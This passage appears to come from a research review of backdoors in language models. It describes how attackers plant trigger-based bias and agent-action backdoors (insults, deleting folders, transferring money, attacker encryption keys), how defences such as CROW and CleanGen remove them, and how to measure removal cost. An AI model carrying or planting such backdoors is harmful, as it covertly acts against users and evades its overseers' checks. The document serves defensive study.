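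A trigger can also be defined by its meaning, with no fixed wording. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to produce a Voldemort quotation when the user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. When they tried the scanner's approach on a backdoor they had trained, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. Their own detector fine-tunes a trusted model to copy the suspect's activations on harmless prompts, then looks for prompts where the two models still differ. This can reveal the subject of the trigger, but a defender would then have to rewrite each prompt to include that subject, and the estimated direction might represent Harry Potter as well as the backdoor.

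The main results come from models with 4 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues also tested the insult backdoor on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, where attack success fell from 100% to 0.5% and harmful responses didn't change. They had added refusals of harmful requests to that model's fine-tuning data, so the better result may be due to firmer refusals as much as to the model's size.

None of the attacks was built to resist this edit. An attacker could try to make removal harder by training the backdoor so that b lies almost entirely in the refusal subspace, which would leave only a short u and require a very large edit. Spreading the backdoor over several directions might also defeat a method that deletes one per layer. A few poisoned examples restored the backdoor in most of the repaired image classifiers, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether they could restore a deleted backdoor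 in a language model.

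## Measuring the cost of removal in language models

The overlap between backdoors and refusal was unplanned, but an attacker could also try to design a backdoor so that removing it makes the model much less useful. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, make this an explicit goal of the attacker and call it costliness.

They measure usefulness with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and define costliness as the change in MMLU score after a defence. Their main model, Llama-2-7b-chat, scores 46% without a backdoor. Guessing would score about 25%, since each question has four options.

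### Five ways to plant a bias

The attacker here builds and publishes the model, so they control all of its training. The backdoor makes the model speak favourably or unfavourably about abortion, OpenAI or Joe Biden. Das and colleagues ran more than 1,000 evaluations, with poisoning rates from 5% to 100%. Another language model scored the answers for negativity from 0 to 1, and the clean model's answers scored 0.13.

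Two of the five attacks use particular words as triggers. The Composite Backdoor Attack (CBA) spreads several trigger words across the prompt, and the backdoor activates only when all of them are present. EmbedX optimises an internal vector that activates the backdoor, then adjusts the vectors of real words to match it.

In the other three, the topic itself is the trigger. Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI) trains the model on answers that GPT-4 wrote when instructed to be biased. The remaining two use Llama's own answers. One uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the other uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer a biased answer to its original one.

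Das and colleagues trained a second version of every backdoor on ordinary answers with the biased text added to the end. They hoped this would entangle the bias with ordinary behaviour, so that removing the bias would damage both. The two overlap in the training text, but Das and colleagues did not measure whether this made the backdoor and the task share neurons or directions.

### CROW and CleanGen

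CROW, one of the two defences, changes the model's weights. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, observed that triggers cause abrupt changes in activations from one layer to the next. Since the defender doesn't know the trigger, CROW imitates its effect on clean text:

1. Run the text through the model and compute the consistency loss, which is the average of 1 − cos(h_l, h_{l−1}) over all tokens and layers. Here h_l is a token's activation vector at layer l.
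2. Change the input vectors slightly in the direction that increases this loss.
3. Train the model to minimise L_text + α · L_consistency, where L_text is the usual loss for predicting the clean text and L_consistency is the consistency loss on the changed input.

This takes 100 clean examples and a few minutes. But ordinary tasks also require a model's activations to change between layers, so a strong penalty on those changes could plausibly harm a model with no backdoor.

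CleanGen does not change the suspect model's weights. As that model generates text, CleanGen compares the probability it gives each token with the probability a second model gives the same token. If the suspect model's probability is much higher, CleanGen replaces the token with one generated by the second model.

The table gives MMLU scores in per cent for the unfavourable backdoors. Each score is an average over topics and poisoning rates, calculated from Das and colleagues' individual results. The first number in each cell is for biased answers alone and the second for joined answers.

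| Attack | Before defence | After CROW | With CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 44 / 44 | 40 / 40 | 46 / 46 |
| EmbedX | 43 / 44 | 38 / 38 | 45 / 45 |
| VPI | 46 / 46 | 40 / 33 | 46 / 46 |
| SFT | 43 / 43 | 32 / 32 | 47 / 47 |
| DPO | 36 / 43 | 29 / 29 | 46 / 46 |

CROW lowered every average, to as low as 29%, while CleanGen kept them all close to the clean model's 46%. Das and colleagues conclude that defences working on the model alone risk reducing its performance when they remove a backdoor, and that CleanGen avoids this loss but requires keeping two models in memory.

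The CleanGen scores are weak evidence about removal. Das and colleagues used the clean original as the second model, so the answers depended partly on a model that scores 46% on its own. A defender who had that model could use it instead of the backdoored one. *CleanGen* (2024) assumes a less capable second model, which must not have a backdoor with the same trigger. CleanGen also doesn't change the weights, so the backdoor is still there when someone turns CleanGen off.

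Das and colleagues give another argument for shared weights, which assumes that backdoor training improved the models' general ability. The training had apparently made them slightly worse, since the SFT models scored only 43% before any defence. Das and colleagues infer an improvement because the SFT models scored slightly above the clean model with CleanGen. On their account, CROW damaged that improvement while removing the backdoor.

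### Was the lost accuracy the price of removal?

Das and colleagues measured their 46% baseline on a clean model with no defence, and they did not apply CROW to a clean model. The losses in the table could therefore come from CROW itself rather than from weights shared by the backdoor and the task.

Their SFT results nearly provide the missing control. At poisoning rates of 5% to 50%, the models trained on biased answers alone scored between 0.11 and 0.17 for negativity, about the same as the clean model. They barely had a backdoor, yet CROW lowered their average MMLU score from 43% to 32%. At 100%, the backdoor worked, with negativity between 0.24 and 0.58, and CROW lowered MMLU by the same 11 points, from 42% to 31%. The favourable backdoors also had little effect, since the clean model was already positive about all three topics, and CROW left those SFT models at 32% too.

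Joining biased text to ordinary answers made a large difference to the final score only in the negative VPI models, where it increased the loss from about 6 points to 13. CROW had not removed the backdoor from these models, so the larger loss is not clear evidence of the intended entanglement. Average negativity fell only from 0.49 to 0.44. On the topic of Joe Biden, it rose from 0.49 to about 0.58, while MMLU fell from 46% to 30%. In the favourable VPI models, joining the texts changed the score after CROW by less than 2 points.

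The DPO models show why the starting score matters. Three of those trained only on unfavourable answers scored between 19% and 23% before any defence, no better than guessing. CROW raised all three, to between 24% and 33%. Comparing these final scores with the clean model's 46% would wrongly attribute to CROW a loss that the attack caused. Joined answers appeared to double the loss from removing the DPO backdoor, from 7 points to 14, but both versions ended at 29%. The whole difference came from the joined version's higher starting score.

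Some DPO models did even worse after CROW, with two of the favourable ones falling to 11% and 12%. A model that had only forgotten the answers should still get about a quarter right by guessing, so the damage to these two was probably that they stopped answering in the form the test expects, not that they lost knowledge.

Das and colleagues expected that removing a backdoor triggered by a topic would lower a model's score more than removing one triggered by words, because a topic might affect more of the model. In the 7-billion-parameter model, CROW lowered the score by 11 points for SFT, which uses a topic as its trigger, and by 4 points for CBA, which uses words. When they repeated the two attacks on a 13-billion-parameter version, the score fell by about 8 points for both.

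CROW's tests also suggest that much of the loss comes from the defence. Min and colleagues used MT-Bench, in which another model rates answers from 0 to 10. On Llama-2-7B with backdoors that make it insult the user, the average score was 2.5 before repair, 3.8 after CROW and 5.3 after plain fine-tuning on the same 100 examples. Plain fine-tuning left more of the backdoor in place, so this comparison alone can't show whether CROW's lower score came from its penalty or from removing the backdoor.

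Varying the penalty helps to separate the effect of removing the backdoor from the penalty's other effects. On a code model, raising α from 5.5 to 11 lowered the MT-Bench score from 3.95 to 3.23. Attack success was already down to 0.87% at the lower setting, so removing what little remained of the backdoor could hardly explain the extra loss. The researchers also applied CROW to a clean Llama-2-7B, where the highest setting reduced the success of a jailbreak attack from 63% to 29%. They did not report that model's usefulness afterwards, which would have been the control that Das and colleagues needed.

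CROW can substantially reduce a model's performance even when nobody has tried to entangle the backdoor with the clean task. CBA's fall from 44% to 40% is a relative loss of 9%, between the 4.5% and 14.8% losses that Kim and colleagues measured after applying CROW to models with ordinary backdoors, though the tests and models differ.

### Backdoors in agents under later fine-tuning

Attackers may care more about whether a backdoor survives than about what its removal costs. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoor survival in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that uses tools to handle files, email and bank accounts. Things like the user's location or language trigger the backdoors, which make the model take actions such as deleting a folder or transferring money.

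A defender who doesn't know the backdoor can install a second one and later train it away, hoping to remove the original too. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) reports that this substantially weakened unknown backdoors in three families of chat models, with no substantial loss on MT-Bench. The result suggests that different backdoors for the same task may share mechanisms. It doesn't imply that they share those mechanisms with the clean task, and the same caveat applies to the features that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

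Huang and colleagues looked at the original backdoor after each step. They trained the model to write a set phrase whenever it recognised a trigger, which let them measure recognition separately from the harmful action. In 100 of 115 experiments, the second backdoor installed successfully, with these effects on the first:

| Outcome | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted: the model still recognises the trigger but no longer takes the original action | 19 |
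| Partly preserved | 10 |
| Persistent | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action at least half the time. This was more common when both triggers were the same type, such as two languages. The original backdoor never persisted in same-type pairs, perhaps because the new training overwrote a link that both backdoors used.

Training the second backdoor away then removed most of what was left of the original backdoor. The original's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of 40 runs, and the agent's success on ordinary tasks changed only modestly. But the model may still have detected the old trigger internally. In one repaired model that behaved normally, a method for translating activations into words found traces of the trigger in the middle layers.

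In another study, ordinary fine-tuning was enough to remove the backdoor. Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, trained Gemini Nano, a 1.8-billion-parameter model, to write encryption code containing an attacker's key when it received one exact prompt. The best models reproduced all 100 characters of a key. After further training on harmless coding examples, none of the models produced any part of a key, even though the new data did not contain the trigger. Perplexity on the malicious answer, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, rose from 1.04 to more than 1,000 in the models that had learned the 100-character key perfectly.

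Lin and colleagues removed their backdoor with further training, whereas the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) survived several kinds of safety training. They suggest two reasons for the difference. Their backdoor was unlike the harmless data used in the later training, while the *Sleeper Agents* backdoor was closer to its safety data. They also counted only exact characters of the key, while *Sleeper Agents* counted any answer of the harmful kind. A model that wrote insecure code with a different key would therefore have passed their test. They did not measure how the extra training affected the model's coding ability.

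### Why survival is not evidence of shared features

A backdoor can survive fine-tuning because it shares features with the task. If training on clean data also strengthens the backdoor, the backdoor will persist along with the task. Huang and colleagues mention a 2026 attack by Cui and colleagues that tries to produce this effect by aligning the gradients of poisoned examples with those of clean ones.

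But a backdoor can also survive because it shares no features with the task, as Liu and colleagues argued for backdoors on idle neurons. A backdoor that survives may therefore overlap with the task completely or not at all.

Whether a backdoor survives later training also depends on details of the data used to plant it. Huang and colleagues replanted five of their most persistent backdoors using example conversations from a different language model. They kept the triggers, harmful actions and later training the same, and the new versions worked just as well at first. The original versions had survived with success rates of 54% to 77%, but later training erased four of the five new ones. The researchers don't know what made the first set of conversations more durable. Planting several backdoors at once also helped them survive, and later training erased only 28 of 78.

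They ran a small test of whether survival is linked to overlap. For eight pairs of backdoors, they counted how many of the 10,000 weights that changed most when they installed the first backdoor were also among the 10,000 that changed most for the second. The overlap averaged 1.0% for persistent backdoors, 1.8% for erased ones and 2.1% for rerouted ones. With only two or three pairs per outcome, these differences are weak evidence. The test also measured overlap between two backdoors rather than between a backdoor and the clean task.

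### Controls for measuring removal cost

A sound measurement starts with a clean twin, a model that has had the same training without the backdoor. If B₀ and B₁ are the backdoored model's scores before and after a repair, and C₀ and C₁ are the twin's, then

removal cost = (B₀ − B₁) − (C₀ − C₁).

For the SFT models, B₀ − B₁ is 11 points. The removal cost would be zero if CROW also lowered a clean twin by 11 points, and 11 points if it left the twin unchanged. Das and colleagues could have trained such a twin on data they already had, using the same prompts with the model's original answers.

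Some recent work tests defences on clean models. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a defence that randomly drops words from the prompt. When it dropped at least 10% of the words, the share of valid answers fell below 60% for the backdoored model and below 70% for a clean one. Much of the damage is evidently unrelated to the backdoor. *Not All Tokens Are Equal* (2026) also reports how several defences affect clean models that handle both images and text.

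The twin needs training data as varied as the backdoored model's. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a twin on harmless examples only, and its success rate on one set of everyday tasks fell to 0%. Its training data repeated just eight tasks, and it never learned to close its reasoning section, so the software ignored its tool calls. Almost any backdoored model would have seemed to perform well compared with that twin.

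Researchers also have to confirm that the repair worked, because damage from a failed repair is not a removal cost. In *Not All Tokens Are Equal*, storing one model's weights at lower precision reduced its average captioning score from 111.1 to 4.5 but removed little of the backdoor. When researchers compare two backdoors, the repairs should leave both with similar attack success rates. Otherwise, one repair may do more damage only because it removed more of its backdoor.

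As with image classifiers, showing that overlap causes the loss in clean-task performance requires varying the overlap alone. The experiment should also test several repairs, because if one repair avoids a loss that another causes, removing the backdoor doesn't require that loss.

Relying on a single run can also mislead. Huang and colleagues trained one of their agents at three learning rates. It completed 62% of its ordinary tasks at both 0.00001 and 0.0001, but none at 0.00003. Without repeated runs, researchers could mistake such a collapse for the effect of a backdoor or its removal.

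The measured cost of removal also depends on the test. MMLU measures knowledge, so it probably would not have shown the rise in harmful responses that Kim and colleagues found.
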